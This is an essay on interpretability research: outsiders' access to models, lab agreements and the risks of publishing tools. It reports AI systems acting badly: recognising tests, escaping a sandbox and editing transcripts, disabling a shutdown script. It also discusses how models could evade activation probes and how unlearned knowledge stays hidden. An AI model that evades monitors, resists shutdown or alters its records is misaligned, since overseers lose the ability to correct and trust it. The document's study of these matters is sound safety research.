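Training sets the weights w, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The GPT-2 tester had dealt with a similar problem more crudely by leaving out the first tokens of each text. The J++ lens also removes words that keep showing up for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so existing J-lens software can use it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds hidden concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. Since the weights are learned, a fair test also needs questions unlike those used to learn them. They released the code, the lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, so others can run such a test.

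Their comparison is also a partial check on the R-lens by people from a different laboratory. They could have presented only their own changes, so their decision to adopt those of the R-lens is better evidence for it than another download or citation would be. The J++ lens soon had outside users too. In November, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applied it to models before and after further training to look for hidden backdoors.

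Also in November, Neuronpedia published a database of neurons, which takes a different approach from the lenses. It covers nine models and has 1.3 million community explanations, compared with about 10,000 from the site's original game. The explanations cover at most about 15% of the 8.6 million neurons, and the total doesn't show how many people took part.

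## How independent of the large laboratories are independent researchers?

Anthropic and outside researchers exchanged ideas about the Jacobian lens, and the outsiders helped to improve it, but only Anthropic can try an improved lens on Claude. Outsiders also rely on the large laboratories for most of the big dictionaries, much of the mentoring, many of the jobs, and some of their ideas about what to study.

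### Models

Outsiders can only read the internals of open-weight models, and many of the strongest, such as Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models, are Chinese. Nanda's team checked the Jacobian lens on a Qwen model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also used one for the public demonstration of the J++ lens, so even Anthropic used a Chinese model to let other people try the method.

The field depends on decisions by companies in China as well as in California. Researchers can keep using the Qwen and DeepSeek weights they already have, but Alibaba or DeepSeek could stop publishing new ones.

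The most capable models are closed, so findings about open models matter for safety mainly if they carry over to closed ones. Methods seem to carry over better than findings. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers countered this by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and steering the model against the difference. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Beginners use nearly the same technique to make GPT-2 small write happier text, but nobody could have discovered by studying GPT-2 that Claude behaved better when it recognised a test.

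Findings about Claude don't always hold in open models. For example, Nanda's team could not find the hidden intermediate steps in Qwen that Anthropic had found in Claude. Running the team's questions on Claude would help explain the difference, but only Anthropic can do that.

Nanda and colleagues don't recommend GPT-2 small as a starting point, because it is so unlike a frontier model that researchers can easily end up studying its quirks. They have the same worry about models deliberately trained to misbehave. Such models still give outsiders a way to study dangerous behaviour. For example, researchers can train an open-weight model to have a hidden goal, then check whether a method finds it.

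Outsiders are most disadvantaged when a closed model does something harmful. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't run the main model (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because the agents had looked for ways to edit them, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated.

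Henry says METR's 91-page report never mentions activations, and concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read it. Outsiders couldn't try without access to its weights. Access might not have helped much, though, since Nanda and colleagues say most interpretability techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought.

Researchers often need the training data to find out where a behaviour came from, but for most open-weight models outsiders get only the finished weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also releases its training materials. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used them to study preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the general gains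 in capability. Researchers might find the same kind of behaviour with a dictionary for Gemma, but they couldn't use it to identify the training examples that caused it.

At the end of November, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share one design and training recipe, and come with versions saved throughout training, so a researcher can start from an earlier version and train it differently. This gives outsiders much more control than they have over Qwen or Gemma. The models are small, though, so a result from one of them would still need checking on a model closer to the frontier.

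### Artifacts

An independent researcher who traces the Dallas example in Gemma relies on two competing laboratories. Anthropic devised the method, and its fellows wrote the code. Google made Gemma and trained the Gemma Scope transcoders that the graphs use.

Neither company can easily take these artifacts back once people have downloaded them. The bigger risk is that they become outdated. Gemma 2's dictionaries still work as well as they did at release, but they describe a model from 2024. If Google doesn't train dictionaries for a newer model, volunteers have to train their own, usually one layer at a time.

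This kind of dependence has probably weakened since 2024. Outsiders can do more without a laboratory's dictionaries by using lenses, neurons and the large models that NDIF hosts, though they still get many of their methods from laboratories. Natural language autoencoders are an exception because they are expensive to train.

### Money, mentors and jobs

Anthropic supervises its fellows' projects and often publishes the results. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the circuit-tracer library as Anthropic fellows, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had helped invent the circuit-tracing method at Anthropic. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson described another fellowship project, on a version of the sparse autoencoder, in Anthropic's own series of research notes.

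Neuronpedia's funding is harder to trace. Decode's page on the donation site Every.org lists one donor, David Chanin, who also contributes to its software. Such pages don't normally list grants, so a laboratory could be supporting the site without appearing there. The open licence would let other people run a copy if Decode ran out of money or came under pressure to remove something.

Goodfire's staff count as independent because they don't work for a frontier laboratory, but the company has ties to two of them. Anthropic owns part of it through an investment, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks with OpenAI's leaders took place while its staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good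 Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. OpenAI is now working with the company.

People also move into the laboratories, including some who have criticised the tools. Josh Engels and Subhash Kantamneni led the study that found sparse autoencoders added little to ordinary classifiers. In December 2025 Engels co-wrote the Google DeepMind team's statement on its new direction, and in 2026 Kantamneni co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo Research when Sharkey and colleagues published their list of open problems in January 2025, and he also signed the DeepMind statement eleven months later.

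These moves suggest that the laboratories value people who find faults in their methods. The moves also take experienced critics out of the independent community. The next critics may hope for the same jobs, and a fellow who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

There is at least one good counterexample. Piotrowski helped build circuit-tracer around transcoders, and later showed with Stepan Shabalin that many transcoder features in late layers nearly duplicate existing neurons. Anthropic's fellowship supported them during the later work. Still, one published criticism is not evidence of how many projects people quietly decided not to pursue.

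### Do outsiders gather around the same few models?

Kantamneni, Wu, Leask, Karvonen, Tian, Korznikov and their colleagues ran six of the best-known outside or partly outside tests of dictionaries, and each test used a Gemma 2 model. Two also used Llama, one used GPT-2 small and one used a small Pythia model, but none used Qwen.

Work with the Jacobian lens used a wider range of models. Of five projects (Nanda's replication, *JLence*, the beginner's test on GPT-2, *Silent Dissent* and the lenses for Olmo 3), three used Qwen and only two used Gemma. This is probably because fitting a lens takes so little compute that researchers can do it for a model of their choice. Anyone who wanted a full set of dictionaries in 2025 had to use a model that Google or Fudan had already covered.

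Eleven projects are too few to describe the whole field, and the comparison has other weaknesses. A test of Google's dictionaries has to use Google's models, so some of the concentration is unavoidable. Qwen may also have become more popular between the two sets of studies. The choice by Korznikov and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they trained their own dictionaries and could have used almost any small open model, but still picked Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

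Using the same model lets researchers compare results directly and soon learn which layers and settings are worth trying. But if Gemma 2 represents some concept in an unusual way, all six studies could contain the same mistake. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main experiments on Llama.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Laboratories also influence outsiders by changing their own research plans. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. The team now starts with a problem that must be solved for very capable AI to go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then picks a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that it can work on with today's models. The team tries the simplest methods first, including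 rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 making dictionaries more accurate for a given number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admits he learned little in the first half of that year, because greater accuracy didn't show whether a dictionary was more useful. The team learned much more once it tested dictionaries on actual tasks.

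One of the team's own investigations shows that the new approach can need few tools, since the researchers never examined the model's activations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. The terminal contained a shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it did this because it was confused by two conflicting instructions, not to preserve itself. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

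Nanda and colleagues think this style of work can suit outsiders especially well, because simple methods need less computing power and engineering. An outsider could try the same rewording on any model available through a paid service, but reading the model's full reasoning may be harder, since companies don't always show it.

Outsiders can go further with models whose weights are open. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the DeepMind team supervised through MATS, compared a base model with a version trained to reason. The two differed mostly at the start of some sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders an earlier step. Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when the base model should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Anyone can try something similar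 when the weights of both versions are public.

Open-ended exploration is easier inside a laboratory. Nanda and colleagues generally advise researchers to give it a fixed time, about two weeks in their own team, and then look for a task that confirms what they have found. They think Lindsey's team at Anthropic can be less strict because it is among the first to see inside new frontier models and has private records of their training, which gives it a good chance of finding something interesting that nobody else has examined. DeepMind's team has also looked through training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, which outsiders can't browse, and found signs that the model recognised tests, along with strange remarks such as "My trust in reality is fading".

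In a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected to the plan, arguing that asking for a practical payoff within ten years steers people away from fundamental discoveries, since Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be used for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. A third thought the approach especially suited a large laboratory, which has the resources to work through a series of tasks.

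If the first commenter is right, outsiders might contribute most by continuing the slow basic research that DeepMind has cut back. Nanda and colleagues don't want that research to stop. They describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but they also want its supporters to test it on practical tasks.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's main aim was previously to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but it continues basic research on how models think and how training changes their behaviour.

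Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. It also wants to explain incidents in which AI systems launched cyberattacks on real targets or tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was thinking when it acted.

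Outsiders can contribute to the first of these aims by building monitors for open-weight models, but only Anthropic can test whether the same monitors work on Claude. Outsiders can do even less about incidents involving Claude, because they have neither its activations nor the full records of what happened.

Independent researchers can more easily take part in the older programme of splitting models into parts. Goodfire's neuron research and the OpenMOSS team's attribution graphs continue it on open models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are putting less effort into this work, so outsiders may have more influence over its direction but fewer large artifacts to work with.

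Researchers outside the large laboratories have always helped set the agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had a lead author from Apollo Research and many co-authors from universities and nonprofits. But Google and Anthropic supply so many mentors that a change in their plans soon affects which projects newcomers can get supervision for.

### Access by agreement

An outsider can also study a closed model if its owner agrees. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Goodfire, whose assignment is the closest to interpretability, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs.

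Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't set up mainly to tell the public whether they are safe.

The other agreements cover publication in more detail. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,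 Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. The table compares Transluce's position with that of someone who downloads Gemma 3 and its dictionaries.

| | Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider can examine | Weights, activations and features | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally; raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
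| How long | Indefinitely | Six weeks |
| Who can take part | Anyone | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Who decides on further access | Nobody needs to | OpenAI |
| What the outsider can publish | Any result | Results on released models, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |
| Who can repeat the work | Anyone with enough computing power | People to whom OpenAI gives similar access |

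Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and report publicly which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These safeguards are meaningful, but if Transluce found that an internal-only model was deceptive, it would tell the committee and not the public. Someone who found the same thing in Gemma could publish the prompts and code immediately.

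METR's earlier work with OpenAI illustrates what a publication review can change. METR (2025) had reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR removed it and says its conclusions stayed the same. Anyone could download gpt-oss and write about it freely, but METR needed approval to publish what it had seen of OpenAI's testing.

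Goodfire has now worked under both arrangements. With Ai2's open materials, it could trace a behaviour to particular training examples, and other researchers can examine the same data. At OpenAI it will have access to far more capable models, but readers will have to rely on what Goodfire and OpenAI choose to publish.

### An extension of the laboratories, or a check on them?

There is a strong case that outside research is an extension of the laboratories. Google trains a model and its dictionaries. An outsider, often with a mentor from Google or Anthropic, finds a flaw or an improvement and publishes it. A laboratory can then apply the result to models the outsider will never see, and may hire the outsider. The R-lens took roughly this route into Anthropic's J++ lens. Criticism can also be useful to a laboratory. Tests of Gemma Scope helped Google decide how its researchers should spend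 their time, but gave nobody outside the company any say over Gemini.

On the other view, people can use a tool without accepting its maker's claims about it. Wu and colleagues used Google's dictionaries to argue that simpler methods do better, and Kantamneni and colleagues used them to challenge an Anthropic result. Sharing the tools also made the criticism harder to dismiss, because the laboratories could rerun the experiments on the same files.

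The second view is more convincing for methods and for open-weight models, where outsiders have already changed what the laboratories do. It is much weaker for closed models. *JLence* could not reproduce, in a model with 9 billion parameters, the selective loss of reasoning that Anthropic had reported in Claude. That doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the two models may differ. An outsider would need access to Claude to find out. Agreements like OpenAI's could eventually provide such access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't yet settled the terms.

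## Can publishing interpretability tools do harm?

Outsiders need a laboratory's tools to check its methods, but publishing those tools makes them available to everyone. Some people fear that a better understanding of AI models will help companies build more powerful ones sooner. Others worry that people will use the tools to get dangerous help from open-weight models, or that future AI systems will learn from published work how humans inspect them. The evidence for these worries varies a great deal, and so do the remedies.

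### Does understanding models speed up capabilities?

Researchers call it a capability externality when safety work unintentionally makes AI systems more powerful. For example, if someone discovers how a model looks up information from earlier in a text, an engineer may be able to design a part that does the same job with less computation.

In April 2023, an essay on an alignment forum discussed whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability work at all. It acknowledged that most advances in AI had come from broad insights and trial and error, and few from a detailed understanding of particular networks. But interpretability may have contributed little only because it didn't work well yet. If the methods became good enough to help with safety, they would probably help with capabilities too. The essay also argued that a few publications would have most of the effect, so someone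 who had published five minor results without causing harm would have learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. It recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made a stronger case for secrecy that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supported interpretability research, and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. Secrecy would also slow the field's growth. But Soares expected that a field good enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and would have to start working in private before then. Soares added that anyone who wanted AI researchers to keep secrets should start with the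 people who openly publish capabilities research.

One contributor to the April essay thought that to detect deception reliably, researchers might have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2. People who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models, since engineers had found current designs largely by guesswork.

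The best-known reply borrows the idea of a "defender's advantage" from biosecurity. Better ventilation protects people against many diseases and barely helps attackers, while research into what viruses can do may help attackers more. According to this reply, most interpretability research is like ventilation. But general methods have a clearer advantage than a very detailed understanding of one phenomenon, and the advantage disappears when people learn how to improve a model without learning why the improvement works.

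The two sides disagree about how much publishing a tool speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. As a toy example, suppose that at the current pace dangerous AI is 10 years away and the safety research it requires will take 12, so safety is two years late. A tool that speeds up safety research by 10% and capabilities research by 1% cuts the delay to about one year. If the percentages are reversed, the delay grows to almost three years. Whether publication does good or harm therefore depends on the size of both speedups, and nobody has measured either.

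Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and participants in the debate drew opposite conclusions from this. One argued that publishing must be good for safety, because each new interpretability researcher makes a large difference to a small field. Another argued that capabilities researchers would make more use of any shared insight because there are more of them. I think the first argument is stronger for dictionaries and feature browsers, which take a lot of labour to turn into findings, and the second is stronger for a single idea that an engineer can copy into a new design.

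Secrecy also has a drawback. In a reply to Soares, one writer argued that interpretability is largely technology, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. The writer would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if, in five years, everyone could easily look inside their models. The GPT-2 dictionaries support the point about fixes, since a reader found the error in Bloom's training code within a day.

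Nanda, who also contributed to the April essay, thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, and that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Nanda also told beginners to worry less, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce an important advance by accident. Another contributor, Stephen Casper, pointed out that making a model easier to interpret often makes it worse at its task. GPT-4 is an extreme case, since it performed much worse when it ran on its dictionary's reconstructions.

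### What became of Hungry Hungry Hippos?

Participants in the debate used a real example, an architecture from December 2022 called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3. A standard language model uses attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. H3 replaces most or all of the attention with state space models, which carry a running summary of the text. The computation they need grows roughly as N log N, where N is the number of tokens, so 10,000 tokens take about 13 times as much computation as 1,000.

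Earlier state space models were poor at recalling a particular token. Given "a 4, b 7, a", a model should continue with "4". In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described how attention does this with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The H3 paper sketches an attention model that solves the recall task, and says the induction heads paper inspired the sketch. H3's designers then built a layer that could do the same without attention.

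*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post on H3, calls this a real case of what had been a mostly theoretical worry. It adds that H3 was unlikely to become the leading architecture or to make powerful AI arrive much sooner. In the replies, a co-author of the April essay said that other capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but that no such advance had held up in larger, state-of-the-art models.

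The later history is less reassuring than that reply. H3 did not replace the standard transformer, but in 2023 one of its designers, Tri Dao, developed a more successful architecture, Mamba, with Albert Gu. Mamba's basic block combines H3's block with a gated perceptron, and Gu and Dao tested Mamba on an induction-head task. AI21, Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Closed laboratories rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work they use.

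Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for H3. Research on state space models began before the induction heads paper, and the engineers working on them might have noticed the recall problem anyway. They took from interpretability a clear account of something attention does well and a small test for it. They did not need a trained dictionary, a feature browser or any other released artifact. H3 is therefore evidence that publishing insights can help capabilities, but it provides very little evidence about publishing tools.

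The risk could grow as models become more expensive. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader noted that most modern improvements seemed to come from trying many small changes to see what worked. When every trial costs more, developers have a stronger reason to look inside the model before choosing what to change.

### Features as training rewards

Goodfire has used interpretability more directly to improve models. A company can easily reward a model for correct mathematics, because a program can check the answer, but checking every claim in a long biography is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues use a model's own activations as a cheap substitute for this checking.

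The team started with answers Gemma 3 12B had written to questions requiring many facts. Another language model, with access to web search, labelled the claims as true or false. They used these labels to train small probes that detect likely falsehoods from activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma wrote several possible corrections or retractions, and other probes graded them. Those grades were the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well.

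Goodfire reports that about 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, or $7 each. With the fact-checking model as the judge, each step would have cost $500 or more, so the same money would have paid for three to five steps. On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced false claims by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

Most of that improvement came from inserting corrections into Gemma's answers, not from a change in the model itself. The corrections themselves accounted for 12.5 percentage points, and their effect on the rest of the answer accounted for another 35, because a model that has just corrected a date is less likely to build further mistakes on it. Only about 10 points came from Gemma making fewer false claims to begin with. Even without the new training, inserting corrections reduced later errors by 24.9%.

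A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and a better product. The general method could matter more than this one use of it, since companies would like a cheap reward for many other qualities that are hard to check. Goodfire's result is better evidence than H3 that interpretability can improve models, because the team measured the improvement directly. But improving the model was the purpose of the research. The work also relied on Gemma's public weights and on probes that Goodfire trained itself, so withholding the public dictionaries would not have prevented it.

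### What do the tools add for someone who already has the weights?

Researchers have used knowledge of models' internals to weaken their safety training. The harm from publishing tools depends on how much they add for someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because that person can also retrain it. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make open models harder to tamper with, notes that many models trained to suppress a subject recover their performance on it after relatively little further training. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous knowledge, capabilities that safety training has only concealed can even come back by accident.

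Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Someone who can't run a model gets little from a dictionary file, and a good engineer can retrain the model without one. People who can run a notebook but lack the money, data or skill for retraining fall in the zone between them.

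Different parts of a release also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a scientific insight helps highly capable people most, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help those who can't pay for the training. A dictionary consists of trained weights, so it should mainly benefit people without much computing power, including many independent researchers and some people who might use it to do harm.

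For small open models, I expect interpretability tools to give people who misuse them only modest extra help, because retraining these models already takes little compute. The extra help could be greater for a very large model, which takes much more hardware to retrain. A precise change might also damage the model's other abilities less than crude retraining does. A useful study would give two groups of testers the same model, time and budget, and give only one group the interpretability tools. Without such a comparison, we know that the tools can contribute to misuse, but not how much more misuse they make possible.

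Shevlane and Dafoe also reject two arguments for publishing. The first is that the most capable attackers already have the knowledge. Less capable attackers may not. The second is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If all researchers reasoned this way, they would publish everything, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

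### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

The tools matter most when a model still contains knowledge that its developer tried to remove. The usual method is unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material. Retraining from scratch without the material would be more reliable, but it costs too much for a large model. Developers usually check whether unlearning worked by asking the model questions about the subject, but a model that answers badly may have either lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

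In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported in the second of their posts on neurons that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘*. The test used cybersecurity questions on 23 models that had undergone unlearning. On closer inspection, 14 of them still favoured the correct answer to most of the questions they could answer before unlearning, although some of these 14 had scored close to chance on the ordinary test.

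Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but different questions and more careful prompting suggested otherwise. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the activations. They compared questions about Harry Potter, whom language models know well, with questions about authors invented for a test. In all ten models, the activations formed a more consistent pattern for Harry Potter. After unlearning, the pattern gave some indication of whether the knowledge could be recovered, but what it indicated depended on the kind of attack.

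Defenders therefore don't yet have a reliable test for removal. *Compared to What?* (2026) checks several such tests against reference models whose state is known. One had learned the facts and kept them. Another was built with early layers identical to the first model's, which guarantees that it still contained the facts, even if its answers didn't reveal them. Even the tests that passed this check gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods.

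Developers and misusers both learn from this research that a model that fails an exam on a dangerous subject may still contain the knowledge. This gives developers a reason not to release a model just because it fails. Interpretability tools can also help both groups. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) turns Anthropic's Jacobian lens into an audit of whether facts remain accessible inside a model after unlearning. Developers can run the audit before release, while they can still act on the result.

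Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a weakness helps defenders when a fix exists and can reach the people who need it. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. But when a researcher published a weakness in 2003 in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Open-weight models are more like the locks, because a developer can publish a better version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

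Publishing the weakness can still protect later models if developers have a better method to use. They can filter dangerous documents out of the training data, so that the model learns less dangerous information. *DETER* combines filtering with suppression of the subject throughout the original training, and found that this made the knowledge much harder to acquire through later retraining than filtering alone or unlearning afterwards did. The experiments used fairly small models, with medicine as the test subject. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies confining dual-use knowledge to modules that the developer can switch on or off. In principle, a company could leave such a module out of the weights it publishes.

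If these methods work, dictionaries and lenses become much less useful to someone who wants to misuse a model, because they can reveal only what the model contains. That person would have to teach the model the subject, which requires suitable material and more training. I think this is a better response to the danger than withholding the tools, though it doesn't address the open models already released.

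### Can AI systems learn how people inspect them?

Companies train models on much of the internet, including papers about interpretability. In a discussion of the defender's advantage, one reader argued that researchers should assume a dangerous future system will already know about any tool they have posted online, what they expect it to show, and how to manipulate it. The reader proposed keeping such research in an encrypted or offline library. *CIR* makes the milder argument that models learn about their own safety controls during training, which could let future models get around them.

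The argument holds only if the system knows about the tool, has a reason to hide something from it, and can change its activations so that the tool misses the relevant thought. The system must also still be able to use that thought to act, because otherwise hiding it would mean giving up the plan.

There is evidence for some of these steps. Current chatbots can explain how a sparse autoencoder works, so models can learn about published tools. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for ways to edit their transcripts. But these cases concern models' behaviour and written records, and don't show a model reading about a probe and then disguising its activations.

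That last step may be hard. A person who has read how a brain scanner works can't choose which neurons fire, but can change the scan by thinking about something else. A model may be in a similar position. It has no obvious way to set the activation at a particular layer to a chosen value, but it might influence the activation indirectly.

Training is a more plausible way for a model to acquire this skill. If a developer rewards a model whenever a probe on its activations classifies it as honest, the model could earn the reward by becoming honest or by representing dishonesty in a way the probe doesn't detect. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, even if the model has no information about the probe, so keeping the probe secret from the public would not prevent evasion.

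Goodfire tried to avoid this problem in its experiment on false claims. The model in training wrote an answer, a frozen copy of the original model read it, and the probes examined only the copy's activations. The trained model could raise its score only by writing something different. After training, the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations, which suggests that it had not learned to evade them. This is encouraging, but it is one experiment on one kind of error. A model could also learn to write false statements that the frozen copy treats as true, so developers who use this method still need to check the answers by other means.

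Similar problems have appeared with tools that detect AI-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. When its developers removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the developers trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make a detection system freely available. The danger comes from having a copy of the detector to practise against, and a paper explaining how it works helps much less.

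Developers could publish the method for building a monitor but keep the trained version used on a particular system private. Two probes trained on different examples can respond to somewhat different things, so techniques practiced for evading a public probe may not work as well against a private one. Lenses are harder to protect this way because anyone with the model's weights can calculate nearly the same Jacobian lens.

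Developers could also keep papers about monitoring out of their models' training data, much as they filter out dangerous biology, but this would make the models less useful for interpretability research. A company could keep one model trained without the papers and another trained on them, but it would then have to trust the second.

Another weakness of secret monitors is that fewer people look for their faults. Outsiders found several faults in the public dictionaries and in early tests of them. A laboratory might have found the same problems itself, but if it hadn't, it would have been relying on a faulty monitor that no outsider could test.

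### How do release policies compare?

None of the usual release policies deals with all of these worries.

| Policy | Example | What it protects | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release of model and tools | Gemma with its dictionaries | Nothing once people have copies | The developer can't take it back |
| Tools for open models only | Anthropic's natural language autoencoders | The internals of closed models | Outsiders can't check findings about those models |
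| Hosted access | Neuronpedia | The operator can limit or stop use | Gives little protection if people can run the tools themselves |
| Delay | GPT-2 in 2019 | Time to prepare a defence | Others may copy the work first |
| Trusted network | Soares's proposal | Insights that could speed up capabilities | Excludes newcomers and reduces outside checking |

Full release, as with Google's Gemma models and their dictionaries, gives outsiders the most freedom. It is also the only policy that nobody can reverse, so a developer should settle questions about dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, withholding a dictionary provides much less protection, because someone else can train one.

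Anthropic takes a middle course by using its tools on Claude and publishing versions for other companies' open models. For example, it used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Templeton and colleagues gave both safety and competitive reasons for keeping Claude 3 Sonnet private. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two, because keeping the model private protects the public from misuse and also protects the company from its rivals.

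Hosted access can give an operator control over how a model is used if no one else has the model. Neuronpedia has less control. It lets visitors steer open models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and it can limit requests or remove a feature. But the models are available elsewhere and the site's code is public, so a determined misuser can steer them without the site. The controls are more useful against casual misuse by people who can't run a model themselves.

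In its January 2026 release notes, Neuronpedia introduced Assistant Axis, a demonstration of a method that limits how far a model can drift from its usual role as an assistant. Neuronpedia invites visitors to try to break the limit, acknowledges that it can be broken, and warns that one example refers to self-harm. This is sensible advice for people using the page, but the notes don't assess whether the release makes misuse easier in general.

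Delay works best when a defender can use the time. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use them to write fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then made and published their own version, partly to show that an attacker could do the same. They also compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common in computer security. The comparison has limits, because a software company can use that month to write a patch, and there is no similar fix for the public's habit of believing fluent text.

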